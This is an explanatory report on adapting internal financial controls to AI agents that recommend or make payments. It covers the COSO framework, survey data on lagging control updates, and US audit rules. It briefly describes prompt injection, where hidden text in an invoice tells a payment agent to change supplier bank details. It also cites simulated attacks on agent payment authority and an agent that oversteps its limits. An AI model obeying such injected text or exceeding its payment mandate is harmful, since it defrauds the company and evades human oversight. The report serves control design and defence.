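# Updating Internal Controls for AI Agents That Recommend or Take Actions

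## Internal controls and what AI agents change about them

An internal control is a process or check that gives an organisation reasonable assurance of meeting its objectives for operations, reporting and legal compliance. Examples include requiring a second signature on a large payment and comparing the accounts with the bank statement each month. Most organisations wrote their controls for work in which people made the decisions and software followed fixed rules. Some now give part of that work to AI agents. An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and carries out steps towards a goal using tools or other systems. It can, for example, read a supplier's invoice, compare it with the order and start the payment without human review.

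The definition of internal control follows the one used by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), a private body sponsored by five associations of accountants, finance executives and auditors. The word "reasonable" deliberately limits the assurance that controls are expected to provide. The US Government Accountability Office's *Standards for Internal Control in the Federal Government* (2025) lists what can defeat even a well-designed system: human error, poor judgment, managers who override the rules, and employees who collude. It also contains the line "People are what make internal control work", which is harder to apply once software makes some of the decisions.

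### A supplier payment made by people

Suppose a factory needs a $2,500 pump. A maintenance supervisor requests it, and a manager with authority over the budget approves the request, which stops staff from buying things the factory does not need. A buyer then sends a purchase order to a supplier on an approved list. Someone outside purchasing maintains that list, which blocks invented suppliers. That person also calls the supplier before changing any bank details, to block the common fraud in which a criminal poses as a real supplier and asks for the next payment to go to a new account.

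When the pump arrives, a warehouse clerk records the delivery so the factory does not pay for goods that never came. An accounts-payable clerk compares the invoice with the order and the delivery record. This comparison, called the three-way match, catches a wrong price or quantity. The accounts-payable clerk records the debt in the ledger, and a treasurer, who cannot add suppliers or record invoices, releases the money. At the end of the month, another employee compares the ledger with the bank statement and finds any invoice the factory paid twice.

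Most of these checks are preventive because they act before the money leaves. The bank comparison is a detective control. It finds an error afterwards and helps only if someone corrects the error in time. GAO tells managers to consider preventive controls first because they generally make the best use of resources and work well against fraud and mistaken payments.

Segregation of duties means dividing responsibility for starting, approving and recording a transaction, and for holding the related assets, so that no single party does all of these. For example, a buyer who invents a supplier still needs a warehouse clerk to confirm a delivery and a treasurer to send the money. Two people acting together can get around this control, as GAO acknowledges. A firm with three office staff may have too few people to divide the work, and then needs another check, such as an owner who reads every bank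 statement.

In many companies, software already performs some of the steps. An automated application control is a check inside the program that handles the transaction. For example, the accounting system compares the invoice, order and delivery, and blocks the payment if the price differs by more than 2%. IT general controls cover access, changes and operations for the systems on which other controls depend. The 2% block gives little protection if any clerk can log in and raise the limit to 20%. GAO also describes a mixed kind of control, in which a person does the checking but relies on information from the system. Examples are a manager approving payments from a list on a screen and a person reviewing an AI agent's proposals.

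Internal control over financial reporting (ICFR) is the part of internal control meant to keep a company's financial statements reliable. It covers supplier payments because an unrecorded invoice makes the company's debts look smaller than they are. It also covers AI agents that start, authorise or record such transactions, according to *Controlling the Agentic Finance Function* (2026), a report by the consultancy Uniqus Consultech.

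### The COSO framework and the three lines

A control framework is a structured set of principles and documented controls that an organisation uses to design and judge its internal control. COSO issued the best-known set of principles in 1992 and updated it in 2013, and it has five components. The control environment is the foundation and includes integrity, board oversight, clear authority and competent staff. Risk assessment identifies what could go wrong. Control activities are the checks themselves, such as the three-way match. Information and communication covers the records and messages people need to run those checks, and monitoring establishes whether the checks still work. GAO uses the same five components for federal agencies, and under its rules a system cannot count as effective if any component is ineffective.

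COSO's 17 principles spell out the components. Seven of them matter most for AI agents.

| Principle | Component | What management does | Example in supplier payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | Control environment | Sets structures, authority and responsibility | Lets only the plant manager approve orders above $10,000 |
| 8 | Risk assessment | Assesses the risk of fraud | Works out how a false supplier could get onto the approved list |
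| 9 | Risk assessment | Identifies and analyses significant change | Reviews the checks before moving to new accounting software |
| 10 | Control activities | Selects and develops control activities | Requires a three-way match before payment |
| 11 | Control activities | Selects and develops general controls over technology | Restricts who can edit the 2% tolerance |
| 16 | Monitoring | Evaluates controls, continuously or at intervals | Rechecks a sample of paid invoices |
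| 17 | Monitoring | Evaluates and communicates deficiencies | Reports a run of duplicate payments to someone who can fix the cause |

The Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) divides responsibility for internal controls. The IIA's *Statements of Position* include a revised version dated 8 July 2026, and *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) summarises it. Management and operating staff form the first line, which owns the risks and runs the controls day to day. The control owner, the named person answerable for a control's design, operation and evidence, normally works in this line. Specialist risk staff in the second line advise, monitor and challenge the first. Internal audit, the third line, gives the board an independent opinion on whether the controls work and takes no management decisions. For supplier payments, the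 head of accounts payable would be in the first line and a financial-risk team in the second, and internal auditors would test the work of both.

### From fixed-rule software to agents

Organisations have already adapted these controls once, for software that does clerical work. Robotic process automation (RPA) uses programs called bots to mimic a person's actions on a screen, such as opening an email, copying the invoice number and pasting it into the accounting system. A bot may contain if-then branches, but it does only what a programmer has specified.

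*Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* (Eulerich, Gruene and Wood, 2024), written as guidance for COSO, sets out 14 requirements for controlling bots. The organisation must keep an inventory of every bot that runs unattended, with its purpose, version and responsible staff, and restrict access to the bots' code by job role. Each change needs a written request, a test and an approval, and someone other than the developer who wrote it must release it into live use. Logs must let an auditor retrace what a bot did, and written procedures must cover incidents, backup and recovery. In interviews for the guidance, many organisations, including Fortune 500 companies, reported trouble with security weaknesses, uncontrolled growth in the number of bots and the loss of knowledge about how the automated process worked.

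Nearly all of these requirements carry over to agents. They were enough for bots because, as Telukunta, Lilis and Baron (2026) explain in *The CASE Framework*, a tester can in principle list everything a fixed program will do before it goes live, so approving the program also approves its behaviour. A tester can't do this for an agent, which picks its own steps towards a goal in response to inputs that no test fully covers.

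How much harm an agent's bad choice can do depends on whether a person must approve it first. A recommending agent proposes an action for a person to approve, while an acting agent carries it out itself. The same software can do both. For example, a company's agent might handle 12,000 supplier invoices a month, averaging $2,500 each. It would recommend a treatment for 8% of them, or 960, and send those to a person for approval. It would pay the other 11,040, worth $27.6 million, without human review. A rule-based bot could also pay invoices, but only those with layouts that a programmer had foreseen and written rules for. The agent can interpret invoices in unfamiliar formats, which previously required a clerk. It can infer that "site attendance, March" refers to a line in a maintenance contract and choose the account to charge.

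### Four assumptions that agents break

Uniqus Consultech identifies four assumptions in traditional control design that agents undermine: that people make the judgments, that systems behave the same way each time, that job roles can keep duties separate, and that changes arrive in managed releases. The failures described here are hypothetical, some taken from professional guidance and some from the invented company, so they show how a control can fail but don't measure how often that happens.

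COSO's principles assume human judgment. Under Principle 5, the organisation holds "individuals accountable for their internal control responsibilities" (KPMG, *The COSO 2013 Framework*, 2017). *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (Emett, Eulerich and colleagues, 2026), a guide that COSO commissioned, describes an accounting team whose AI system recorded accruals from past invoice patterns, with no individual making the decision. An accrual is a cost that a company records before the invoice arrives, because it has already received the goods or services. When a supplier moved from monthly to quarterly billing, the system did not detect the change and did not record the monthly accrual. The team caught the gap in its month-end analysis, but the books closed late and the omission contributed to an adjustment the following month.

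Nobody had decided that the company owed that supplier nothing. A clerk might also have missed the change, but a manager could have asked the clerk why. Adding an approver only partly fixes this. Uniqus Consultech gives the example of an agent that drafts both the accrual and the rationale the reviewer reads. If the reviewer only glances at the draft, the agent has in effect made the judgment, and it has gone from recommending actions to taking them without any change to its permissions.

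AI agents are also less repeatable than fixed rules. A fixed rule always gives the same result for the same input, so a tester can try each branch and rely on the results until someone changes the program. An agent can give different results for identical or nearly identical inputs. Suppose a supplier sends the invented company the same $2,500 invoice twice, first as a clean PDF and then as a crooked scan with a blurred reference number. The agent might flag the scan as a duplicate in April, but in May, given a similar pair, read the blurred number as a new one and pay again. Similarly, Emett and colleagues describe a contract-reading tool that was accurate on clean PDFs and far less accurate on scanned faxes. Such errors are hard to spot because the wrong output looks just like a right one. A bot will often stop with an error message when it can't read a field, whereas an agent may fill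 in a plausible number. Emett and colleagues therefore advise organisations to treat each output as a claim that needs validation.

Separating duties by job role works when each person has one job and a matching login, but an agent may hold permissions that belonged to several jobs. Uniqus Consultech gives the example of a single system identity that can propose a customer credit, write the justification and post the credit to the accounts. If the agent wrongly concludes that the factory overcharged the customer, it cancels a valid debt and no one else sees the entry. A routine review of user access may miss this, because a list of accounts and roles alone does not show what an agent can do through its tools.

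The same weakness in supplier payments makes fraud easier. If the invoice agent can also edit suppliers' bank details, a criminal can hide text in an invoice that instructs the agent to change them, an attack known as prompt injection. The employee who used to phone the supplier to check such changes is no longer there to stop it.

Ordinary software changes when the company installs a release, so the company can test it then. An agent's behaviour depends on its model, its prompt (the written instructions it works from), its data sources, its tools and its thresholds, and several of these can change without a release. A vendor can alter a model without changing the name or address the company uses to call it. In the contract-reading case, a vendor updated the software that turns scanned images into text, and the tool's performance fell. Quarterly monitoring caught the fault and the team restored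 the old version within 24 hours, but the fault could have gone unnoticed for almost three months between checks. Changes made inside the company can be equally hard to see. If an employee rewords the agent's prompt to clear a backlog and tells nobody, Uniqus Consultech considers that "an unauthorized program change".

### How much has to change

Emett and colleagues hold that the 2013 framework still stands and only its application changes, because its five components describe what must be present for an organisation to meet its objectives reliably and do not prescribe any technology. *Considering Recent COSO Guidance*, an article from TSCPA, a Tennessee accountants' society, also says the framework still applies, but adds that the traditional way of applying it often depends on systems that are repeatable, traceable and governed by defined logic.

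Uniqus Consultech also calls the framework sound, but its rereading of the principles shows how much has to change in applying them. Under principle 3, management enforces limits on the agent by technical means and names a person who answers for it. The fraud assessment under principle 8 covers manipulated documents and indirect routes to suppliers' bank details. A vendor's model update counts as a significant change under principle 9, even though the company did not ask for it. Segregation of duties under principle 10 depends on what each piece of software can do, and the general controls under principle 11 extend to prompts and the agents' own logins. Principle 16 calls for new tests after any material change. Under principle 17, management evaluates an agent that exceeded its limits as a possible deficiency, whether or not a wrong payment resulted. Emett and colleagues go further and suggest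 that the definition of a control failure may have to change from pass or fail towards tolerance ranges on several measures at once.

Telukunta and colleagues call for new structures. They argue that organisations are applying methods built for fixed automation to four different problems: single agents, groups of interacting agents, teams of people and agents, and whole fleets running at a volume nobody can inspect. They think each problem needs its own discipline. For human oversight, they draw on the law of requisite variety from cybernetics, the study of regulation and feedback. The law states that a regulator can keep a system within bounds only if its range of responses matches the range of disturbances. By that argument, a few reviewers cannot supervise thousands of varied agent decisions unless other mechanisms filter the decisions first.

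As evidence, they report that 82% of documented agent failures in live use crossed more than one of their four layers, and that all 35 public deployments they scored fell in the lowest band of their maturity scale. Both figures come from sorting public material into categories they created. The figures show that the scheme can describe failures, but not whether a company applying COSO's principles properly would have missed them. The criticism is also aimed mainly at DevSecOps, the practice of building security checks into software releases, which corresponds roughly to just one part of COSO's framework, principle 11.

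*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) takes a middle position. It presents its new mechanism as an extension of first-line control and leaves risk monitoring and internal audit in place. The agent may propose a payment but has no standing power to make one. A separate fixed-rule program checks the proposal against the agent's mandate, the current policy and any required approvals, then issues a single-use permission for exactly that payment. In 36 simulated attacks, including swapped recipients and missing approvals, an agent with direct access let all 36 through, a version with common checks in the software around the agent let 20 through, and the separate program let none through. All three accepted the eight legitimate cases. The test used prepared cases and no live AI model, and Gong and colleagues point out that a mandatory check produces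 a perfect score by design. The comparison helps in deciding where to put the check but gives little indication of how many attacks a real company would face or stop.

That program would fit easily under principle 10, and so would much of what Telukunta and colleagues ask for with single agents. Their case for something new is stronger where agents interact, because approving each agent separately does not show how they will behave together. A company with one invoice agent can probably work within COSO's framework for now, but a company with two hundred agents that share data and pass tasks to each other has less reason to be confident that it can.

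## How many organisations have not updated their controls, and why

In a June 2026 survey of senior finance leaders, 30% said their organisation had not updated its internal control framework in the past year to account for AI agents that take or recommend actions (Avalara, *Agents of Change*, 2026). Avalara, a US company that sells tax-compliance software and AI agents, hired the research firm Censuswide to run the survey. Most surveys of AI governance cover policies, maturity or confidence, but Censuswide asked when the control framework itself last changed, so its survey comes closest to measuring how many organisations are behind.

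### What the 30% figure measures

Censuswide surveyed 1,505 chief financial officers and other senior finance leaders between 15 and 22 June: 505 in the UK, 500 in the US, and 250 each in Australia and India. All worked for companies, mostly mid-sized, with revenue of at least $10 million. The survey included only people whose organisations had deployed, piloted or actively evaluated AI agents in the previous 12 months.

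Avalara's report does not include the survey question, but a footnote in Avalara's (2026) press release lists the answers behind the headline figure. Of all respondents, 17% said their organisation last updated the framework 13 to 23 months earlier, 9% said "within the last two years", and 2% said more than two years earlier. Another 2% were in the middle of an update. None of the four answers is "never", so most of the organisations in the headline figure had updated their controls, but more than a year earlier.

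Those dates are a little odd. For someone answering in June 2026, 13 to 23 months earlier was roughly July 2024 to May 2025, when far fewer finance departments had agents. Some respondents may have given the date of their last general revision, even if it didn't cover agents. The first two answers also overlap, so the split between 17% and 9% means little.

Avalara gives no breakdown of the other 70%. They presumably updated their controls within the past year, but the group could include people who didn't know. A recent update also doesn't show that the controls are adequate, because each respondent decided what counted as an update. It might be one new paragraph in a policy or a complete rebuild of the payment limits. In the same survey, 46% said their plans for responding to AI incidents were untested or unfinished. Since only 30% were in the "not updated" group, at least 16% of all respondents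 were outside it and still lacked a finished, tested plan.

The 30% figure may also exaggerate the problem. A company that had watched three vendor demonstrations and bought nothing qualified for the survey, even though it had no agent to write controls for. Avalara does not give a separate figure for companies that had deployed agents.

The finance leaders surveyed were reporting on their own departments and had reason to make them look current. Avalara benefits if readers conclude that controls are lagging and that they need agents with controls built in. *How the race to deploy AI agents is outrunning finance governance* (Arora, 2026), a company blog post, moves directly from the survey findings to Avalara's own products. Random sampling error would be only about two percentage points at this sample size, so the uncertainty about what the answers mean matters far more.

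### How other surveys compare

The closest comparison is a poll of 202 senior AI decision-makers at US public companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, published in September by the accounting and consulting firm EY (2026). Among the 91% whose companies used agents, 49% said they had not tailored their governance framework to them, according to EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026). Yet 98% of these companies had a formal AI policy, according to *EY AI Risk & Governance Survey* by Neely (2026), an AI governance adviser. An auditor can evidently learn little from an AI policy about whether anyone has changed the controls over a particular agent.

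Other surveys applied stricter tests. In *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026), the consultancy McKinsey scored about 500 organisations on a four-level scale from basic practices to a comprehensive programme. For its *2026 AI Impact Survey Report* (2026), the accounting firm Grant Thornton asked 950 senior leaders how confident they were of passing an independent audit of their AI governance within 90 days. CIO Dive reported that Deloitte surveyed more than 3,000 business and IT leaders in 24 countries about how they govern autonomous agents.

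The research firm Vanson Bourne asked 3,600 decision-makers whether their company needed a better way to approve, monitor and control AI. Pogorelec (2026) describes the answers in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*. In December, EY (2026) released a global survey of 1,754 business and government leaders, conducted with Oxford Economics. The survey measured how many organisations could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them.

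| Survey | Who answered | What counts as falling short | Share falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avalara | 1,505 finance leaders | No framework update for agents in the past year | 30% |
| EY's US poll, in EconoTimes | Agent users among 202 AI decision-makers | Governance framework not tailored to agents | 49% |
| McKinsey | About 500 organisations | Below level 3 of 4 in agent governance and controls | About two-thirds |
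| Grant Thornton | 950 senior leaders | Not strongly confident of passing an audit in 90 days | 78% |
| Deloitte, in CIO Dive | Over 3,000 business and IT leaders | No mature model for governing agents | About 80% |
| Vanson Bourne, in Pogorelec | 3,600 decision-makers | Needs a better way to approve, monitor and control AI | 87% |
| EY's global survey, in EconoTimes | 1,754 business and government leaders | No monitoring, detection and recovery across most or all agents | 94% |

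Surveys that set a harder test mostly report a higher percentage of organisations falling short, so the figures conflict less than they seem to. Many more organisations have made some change to their framework than can monitor nearly every agent and recover from its mistakes. The surveys all found that organisations have deployed agents faster than they have built controls for them.

The average of the seven figures, about 69%, has no clear meaning because the surveys covered different groups of companies and different kinds of AI. EY's 49% covers only companies that use agents, while Avalara's 30% includes some that don't. Vanson Bourne asked about all kinds of AI, including chatbots and the rule-following bots that companies have run for years. A finance chief, an IT director and a risk officer in the same company might also answer differently.

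Survey results also vary with company size. In the Vanson Bourne survey, 90% of companies with revenue between $500 million and $5 billion wanted better controls, compared with 70% of larger ones. Avalara surveyed mostly mid-sized companies and EY surveyed billion-dollar ones, so their results could differ by many points even if both had asked the same question. Most of the firms behind these surveys sell advice or software for AI governance, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement among seven independent studies would be.

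### Pressure for speed

Avalara did not publish the reasons the 30% had for not updating their controls. It published the whole sample's answers about pressure, expertise and accountability, but did not link them to the delay. McKinsey asked about barriers, but only to responsible AI practices in general. The proposed causes of delay are therefore based partly on what respondents reported and partly on what commentators inferred. None is based on an academic study that tracked which companies revised their controls and when.

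Avalara emphasises the pressure to deploy agents quickly. In its survey, 71% of respondents said the pressure they felt was entirely (29%) or mostly (41%) about speed, with the missing point due to rounding. Another 7% said it was mostly (6%) or entirely (1%) about governance, and the remaining 22% presumably felt both about equally. Career pressure to prove that agents were worth the investment affected 92%.

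However, respondents who felt pressure to move fast did not necessarily neglect their controls. If the 70% outside the "not updated" group did update within the year, at least 41% of all respondents updated despite feeling pressure mainly about speed, because the 71% who felt that pressure and the 70% who updated add up to 41 points more than 100%. In that case, speed pressure alone can't explain why others did not update. It may still contribute, but showing that would require comparing update rates between respondents who felt the pressure and those who did not, and Avalara has not published that comparison.

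Country figures might have helped test whether pressure for speed delays updates to controls. Avalara's (2026) separate release for Australia gives less lopsided results, with 59% feeling pressure mainly about speed and 12% putting governance first. If that pressure causes delay, a larger share of Australian companies should have updated their controls, but the release doesn't report that share.

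EY's US poll is stronger evidence because it concerns what companies did. *AI leaders fear rapid tech deployment is encouraging staff to bypass governance* (Gonzalez, 2026) reports that 47% of the decision-makers knew their organisation had bypassed governance processes to deploy AI faster. In an earlier poll of technology companies, EY (2026) found that 85% of leaders put speed to market ahead of exhaustive vetting, and that 52% of department-level AI projects ran without formal approval or oversight. When a department doesn't ask for approval, it doesn't prompt anyone to check whether the existing controls still fit.

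The Vanson Bourne survey asked about priorities and Avalara's asked about pressure, so their seemingly opposite results can both be true. A finance director can believe that controls matter most and still have a boss who pushes for a quick launch. Strong governance, access controls and responsible use were among the highest priorities for 45% of Vanson Bourne's respondents, while 26% named deploying AI as quickly as possible. Many evidently want both speed and control, as 87% said AI projects needed faster authorisation, and 91% of those also wanted more effective approval, monitoring and control.

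### Missing expertise

In Avalara's survey, 76% of respondents lacked dedicated in-house expertise to understand how their AI agents work. That figure combines four answers: 20% said their finance department was trying to hire or train someone, 20% relied on their company's IT team, 20% relied on the agent's vendor, and only 16% had nobody responsible.

Calling all of this a lack of in-house expertise is a stretch, because some of these organisations rely on their own IT teams. Without them, the figure falls to 56%. Finance departments have always depended on IT staff for access controls and software changes, and this need not delay an update. Dependence on the vendor is more worrying, since the vendor has an interest in reassuring its customer and does not know the customer's other controls. FM magazine's *Are finance leaders moving too fast on agentic AI?* gives a narrower count from the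 survey, in which 36% had no one specifically responsible for understanding the agents, and more than half of those were hiring or developing staff.

EY (2025) tested executives' knowledge of controls, which is better evidence than a question about staffing. In mid-2025 it asked 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in revenue to identify the appropriate controls for five AI-related risks. On average, only 12% answered correctly. Chief risk officers did slightly worse, at 11%.

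The result is hard to judge because the press release does not show the questions or the correct answers. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the task was probably harder than a four-option question, perhaps requiring executives to pick every suitable control from a longer list. The score also depends on EY's view of which controls are appropriate. The result does not show that 88% of executives know nothing about controlling AI. But these executives approve budgets for control work, and the result makes it less surprising that some don't see what needs changing.

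McKinsey's evidence is more direct because its respondents reported the cause themselves. Nearly 60% named knowledge and training gaps as the main barrier to putting responsible AI practices in place, up from about 50% a year earlier. Those practices cover far more than internal controls, but no other explanation for the delay has better support.

At the invented company with 12,000 monthly invoices, such a gap could delay an update. The head of accounts payable understands the three-way match but does not know that rewording the agent's prompt can change which invoices reach a person. The IT manager knows this but has never thought of the prompt as part of a financial control. Each could honestly report that nothing in their area needs revising.

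### Unclear ownership

In many organisations, it isn't obvious who should start updating the controls. In the Avalara survey, 23% of respondents said that accountability for a significant agent error would be unclear (17%) or that no individual or team would be accountable (6%). Another 22% said the vendor would be primarily accountable where the contract provided for that. The rest named the person who deploys or manages the agent (20%), the team that does so (19%) or the executive who approved the investment (16%).

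Asked who was to blame after an error, 45% named either nobody in particular or an outside company. A vendor may have to pay compensation for an error, but it won't rewrite its customer's payment controls. However, a company could be vague about blame and still have a clear control owner for accounts payable.

In the Vanson Bourne survey, 37% said AI had made it unclear who owns a decision. Fierce Network's *AI governance gap widens as enterprises race to deploy agentic AI* describes an IBM survey which found that two-thirds of executives were responsible for outcomes in systems they did not fully control. Grant Thornton reports that three in four boards had approved major AI investments, yet 48% had not set expectations for governing them.

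McKinsey found that organisations with clear ownership of responsible AI averaged 2.6 on its four-level maturity scale, against 1.8 for those without a clearly accountable function. The difference is large, but it does not prove that naming an owner speeds up control changes. A well-run company is likely both to name owners and to update its controls. Governance is also one of the five dimensions McKinsey scores, so clear ownership may raise the score directly.

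### Calendars, staffing, vendors and guidance

Commentators often blame infrequent reviews. EM360Tech, a technology publication, argues that most governance models still assume annual policy refreshes, quarterly risk reports and occasional audits. One US finance leader in the Avalara survey complained that the reviews themselves are slow: "The agent acts in milliseconds, but our compliance reviews take hours." That is one person's description of a pilot.

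Annual reviews are a poor explanation for the 30%. A company that revised its framework every year would have done so within the past 12 months, so Avalara's survey would count it as up to date. The 28% whose last update was more than a year ago must have skipped a yearly revision, held a review that changed nothing, or had no yearly cycle. Annual reviews could do more harm among the 70% that count as up to date. A company that revised its controls in July 2025 and gave an agent payment authority in February 2026 would be in this group, even though its controls were written before the agent had that authority.

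Short-staffed control teams are a plausible cause, but the evidence is mostly indirect. McKinsey lists resource and budget constraints among the largest barriers to responsible AI measures, alongside the knowledge gaps. In the IBM survey, 70% of executives said internal teams deployed AI faster than IT could track it. Grant Thornton argues that central review bodies become overwhelmed as AI uses multiply, but this is its own analysis and it gives no figure. EY found that 90% of executives had trouble recruiting and keeping cybersecurity staff who could manage AI products, according to Cybersecurity Dive. However, a shortage of security specialists does not establish a shortage of people who write and test financial controls.

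A company can also acquire an agent without making a purchase that anyone would review. Suppose the invented company's accounting software gains an "assistant" in a routine update, and a clerk turns on its option to approve small invoices. No project starts, so nobody thinks to revisit the controls. None of the surveys measures how often this happens, but Avalara's figures suggest that many companies would not stop it. A third of respondents formally required no safeguards before a vendor's agent could operate, and only 28% required logs showing how it reached its decisions. A company that sets no conditions for letting an agent in also has no natural point at which to ask whether its controls need changing.

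Late official guidance is the weakest of the proposed explanations, at least for companies that already follow COSO. Principle 9 of the 2013 framework already required management to identify and analyse significant changes, and letting software choose which suppliers to pay is clearly one. The COSO guide by Emett and colleagues dates from 2026, so a company answering Censuswide in June had less than six months to apply it, which might excuse an unfinished update.

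Uncertainty about regulation may have made some companies hesitate to update their controls. In Grant Thornton's survey, 54% of chief operating officers worried about regulatory and compliance uncertainty around agents, compared with 20% of chief information and technology officers. But McKinsey found that security and risk concerns ranked well ahead of regulatory uncertainty as a barrier to scaling agents. Both firms asked about worries or obstacles to using agents rather than updating controls, and someone who worries about regulation might update controls sooner.

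### When waiting is reasonable

Some of the 30% may have had good reason to wait. If an agent only recommends payments and the same manager still approves them, the existing control remains in place. Rewriting the framework for a three-month pilot could waste effort, especially if the company then drops the agent or buys another that works differently. Few organisations have gone much beyond pilots in any one part of the business. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in May and June 2026, IT had the highest share reporting that they were scaling agents, at 12%, according to IDM's *Agent Use Follows Industry Value, Not Hype*.

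Avalara's own data support this defence. Avalara asked respondents how much autonomy agents had in seven kinds of work, and in every one the most common arrangement was for the AI to recommend and a person to approve. Some respondents let agents act autonomously, which means that people review only the exceptions, according to FM magazine. Their share was 19% in financial planning and analysis, 14% in financial reporting and close, 11% in accounts payable, customer billing and legal review, and 10% in tax and compliance and in procurement.

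Other surveys give higher or lower figures because they define autonomy differently. Grant Thornton found that only 5% of organisations let agents carry out high-stakes decisions without human review. In EY's global survey, 41% let agents make or approve material business decisions and 21% let them initiate financial transactions, though a person may still have to release a payment that an agent initiates. Vanson Bourne's figures range from 54% to 59% for different kinds of AI, but they include systems that act within defined rules, as ordinary bots have done for years.

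The companies with no good excuse are those that let agents act but have not updated their controls. For accounts payable, this group could be anywhere from zero to 11% of the respondents Avalara asked about that process, because Avalara does not show how many gave both answers. Even 11% is much smaller than 30%, although including the other six processes would make the group larger.

The defence fails once the approval becomes a formality, as with the accruals whose reviewer only glances at the agent's draft. If the invented company started cautiously by having one clerk approve all 12,000 of the agent's recommendations each month, the clerk would have 48 seconds for each invoice, assuming about 160 working hours, no breaks and no other duties. The clerk would probably soon approve whatever appeared on the screen, while the company's framework still listed a human approval.

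An approval also covers only the action it was designed for. A manager who checks the amount on an invoice may not see that the agent has changed the supplier's bank details or charged the cost to the wrong account. Waiting to update controls is therefore safe only for actions that the agent is technically unable to take alone and that a person with enough time and information actually checks.

The invented company fails that test for most of its invoices. The 960 that go to a person each month could perhaps stay under the old approval control for a while. The agent pays the other 11,040 without a person's approval, so the company should have revised its controls before the agent paid the first one.

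## The laws and standards a revised control framework has to meet

The invented company's duty to revise its controls comes from older rules on authorising payments and keeping reliable accounts. How much those rules require depends on where the company lists its shares and what else it uses agents for. No law required it to revise its controls simply because it installed an agent, and most of the guidance that mentions agents by name is voluntary.

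### What the management of a US listed company must do

Suppose the invented company lists its shares in the US. Since 1977 the Securities Exchange Act has required such companies to keep accounting controls that give reasonable assurance that transactions follow management's "general or specific authorization". A manager who signs off a payment gives a specific authorisation. The 11,040 invoices that the agent pays each month without review depend on a general one, so the company needs a record of what management allowed the agent to pay and within what limits. A software permission alone is poor evidence of what management approved, because an administrator may have granted more access than that.

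The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which Congress passed after the Enron and WorldCom accounting frauds, added a public reporting requirement. Under section 404 and the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), management must assess ICFR every year and publish its conclusion. It must use a recognised framework that has been through public consultation, and most US companies use COSO's 2013 framework. Management can't call its controls effective if it finds even one material weakness. A material weakness is a control deficiency, or a combination of deficiencies, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material error in the accounts won't be prevented or detected in time.

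An invoice agent that pays about $331 million a year without review can reach that threshold quickly. If a $5 million error would matter to the company's investors, mistakes affecting 1.5% of that sum would be enough, provided they all distorted the accounts in the same direction and no later check caught them. A company can have a material weakness before the agent makes any wrong payments, because the test is whether such an error could reasonably happen.

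Management's annual conclusion describes the controls on the last day of the financial year. A company could run an agent with weak controls from February to October, repair them, test the repair and still report effective controls in December. Quarterly rules partly close this gap by requiring management to disclose any change that has materially affected ICFR, or is reasonably likely to, and requiring the chief executive and chief financial officer to personally certify the report. Letting an agent pay 92% of invoices that clerks used to approve would probably count as such a change. A vendor's model update is harder to judge. Many updates will have no material effect, but management has to know about an update before it can conclude that.

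Management also has to look beyond the agents that write to the ledger. In *The Importance of a Comprehensive Risk Assessment by Auditors and Management*, Munter (2023), then the SEC's chief accountant, criticised managers and auditors who concentrated on direct risks to financial reporting and disregarded wider problems in the business. For example, if a purchasing agent leaks supplier data after a prompt injection, the accounts may be unaffected, but the agent that pays invoices could have the same weakness.

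### The auditor's opinion

At larger listed companies, the external auditor must also give an opinion on ICFR under AS 2201, a standard of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies. The auditor identifies the controls that matter most to the accounts, tests their design and operation, and must give an adverse opinion if there is a material weakness at year-end. Most smaller companies, and newer ones that qualify as emerging growth companies, are exempt from this audit.

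More companies may become exempt from the audit. According to the Center for Audit Quality's *ICFR's Role in the Public Company Accountability Framework* (2026), an SEC proposal would sort companies into two main classes, large accelerated filers and non-accelerated filers, and let more of them use lighter requirements. The proposal had not been adopted as of September. Exempt companies would still have to make their own annual assessment under Sarbanes-Oxley.

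Under AS 2201, an auditor who has tested a fully automated control may rely on that result in later years without repeating the test, if the control has not changed and the controls over access, program changes and operations still work. The fixed 2% limit on price differences could qualify, but an agent is a poor candidate because its model can change without notice and its answers can vary. A company that replaces fixed rules with an agent may therefore face more audit testing each year, which is one reason to keep the fixed rules alongside the agent.

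AS 2201 also covers outside firms that process a company's transactions. Management and the auditor need evidence about the relevant controls at such a firm, often from a report by the firm's own auditor. If a vendor hosts the invoice agent, management and the auditor should check whether the report on the vendor's controls covers the AI model.

A newer PCAOB rule requires auditors to assess the reliability of electronic information, such as invoices, that a company received from outsiders and passed on to the auditor, including whether the company changed it. The rule covers audits of financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025. The Center for Audit Quality (2025) reported that, under a PCAOB policy statement, the regulator would not penalise an auditor for skipping separate tests where the chance that the company had changed the information and made it unreliable was no more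 than remote. Auditors will find that harder to conclude if an agent extracts the figures and the company discards the original PDF.

In a practice aid issued in October, the American Institute of CPAs similarly advised auditors of private companies to find out early how far a company relies on AI in its financial reporting. This includes indirect reliance through other parts of the business, according to *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors* (Bacudo, 2026).

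### What US regulators have said about AI

The SEC has so far explained existing duties instead of writing new ones. At a conference in June 2026, Michal Dusza, a deputy chief accountant, said the variety of tools and the pace of change made it hard to write anything prescriptive. Ho reports in *SEC Staff Eye AI Reminders, Not Prescriptive Rules, for Financial Reporting* that Dusza pointed companies to COSO's framework and the SEC's existing guidance for management. Dusza also asked whether managers knew which of their service providers used AI, what assurance those providers gave, and how often companies updated their risk assessments now that employees at every level could introduce AI tools.

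Dusza had suggested that reminders might follow, and they came on 3 December. Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl issued a statement about using "super intelligence" in financial reporting, subtitled "The Guiding Principles Still Hold" (Newsroom America, *SEC Chief Accountant Kurt Hohl Addresses Responsible Use of Super Intelligence*, 2026). "Super intelligence" here means AI in general. President Trump has been trying to rename the technology and said in November that the SEC planned to make the term mandatory (Bramwell, *Trump Says SEC Plans to Mandate Use of ‘Super Intelligence’ Term*, 2026).

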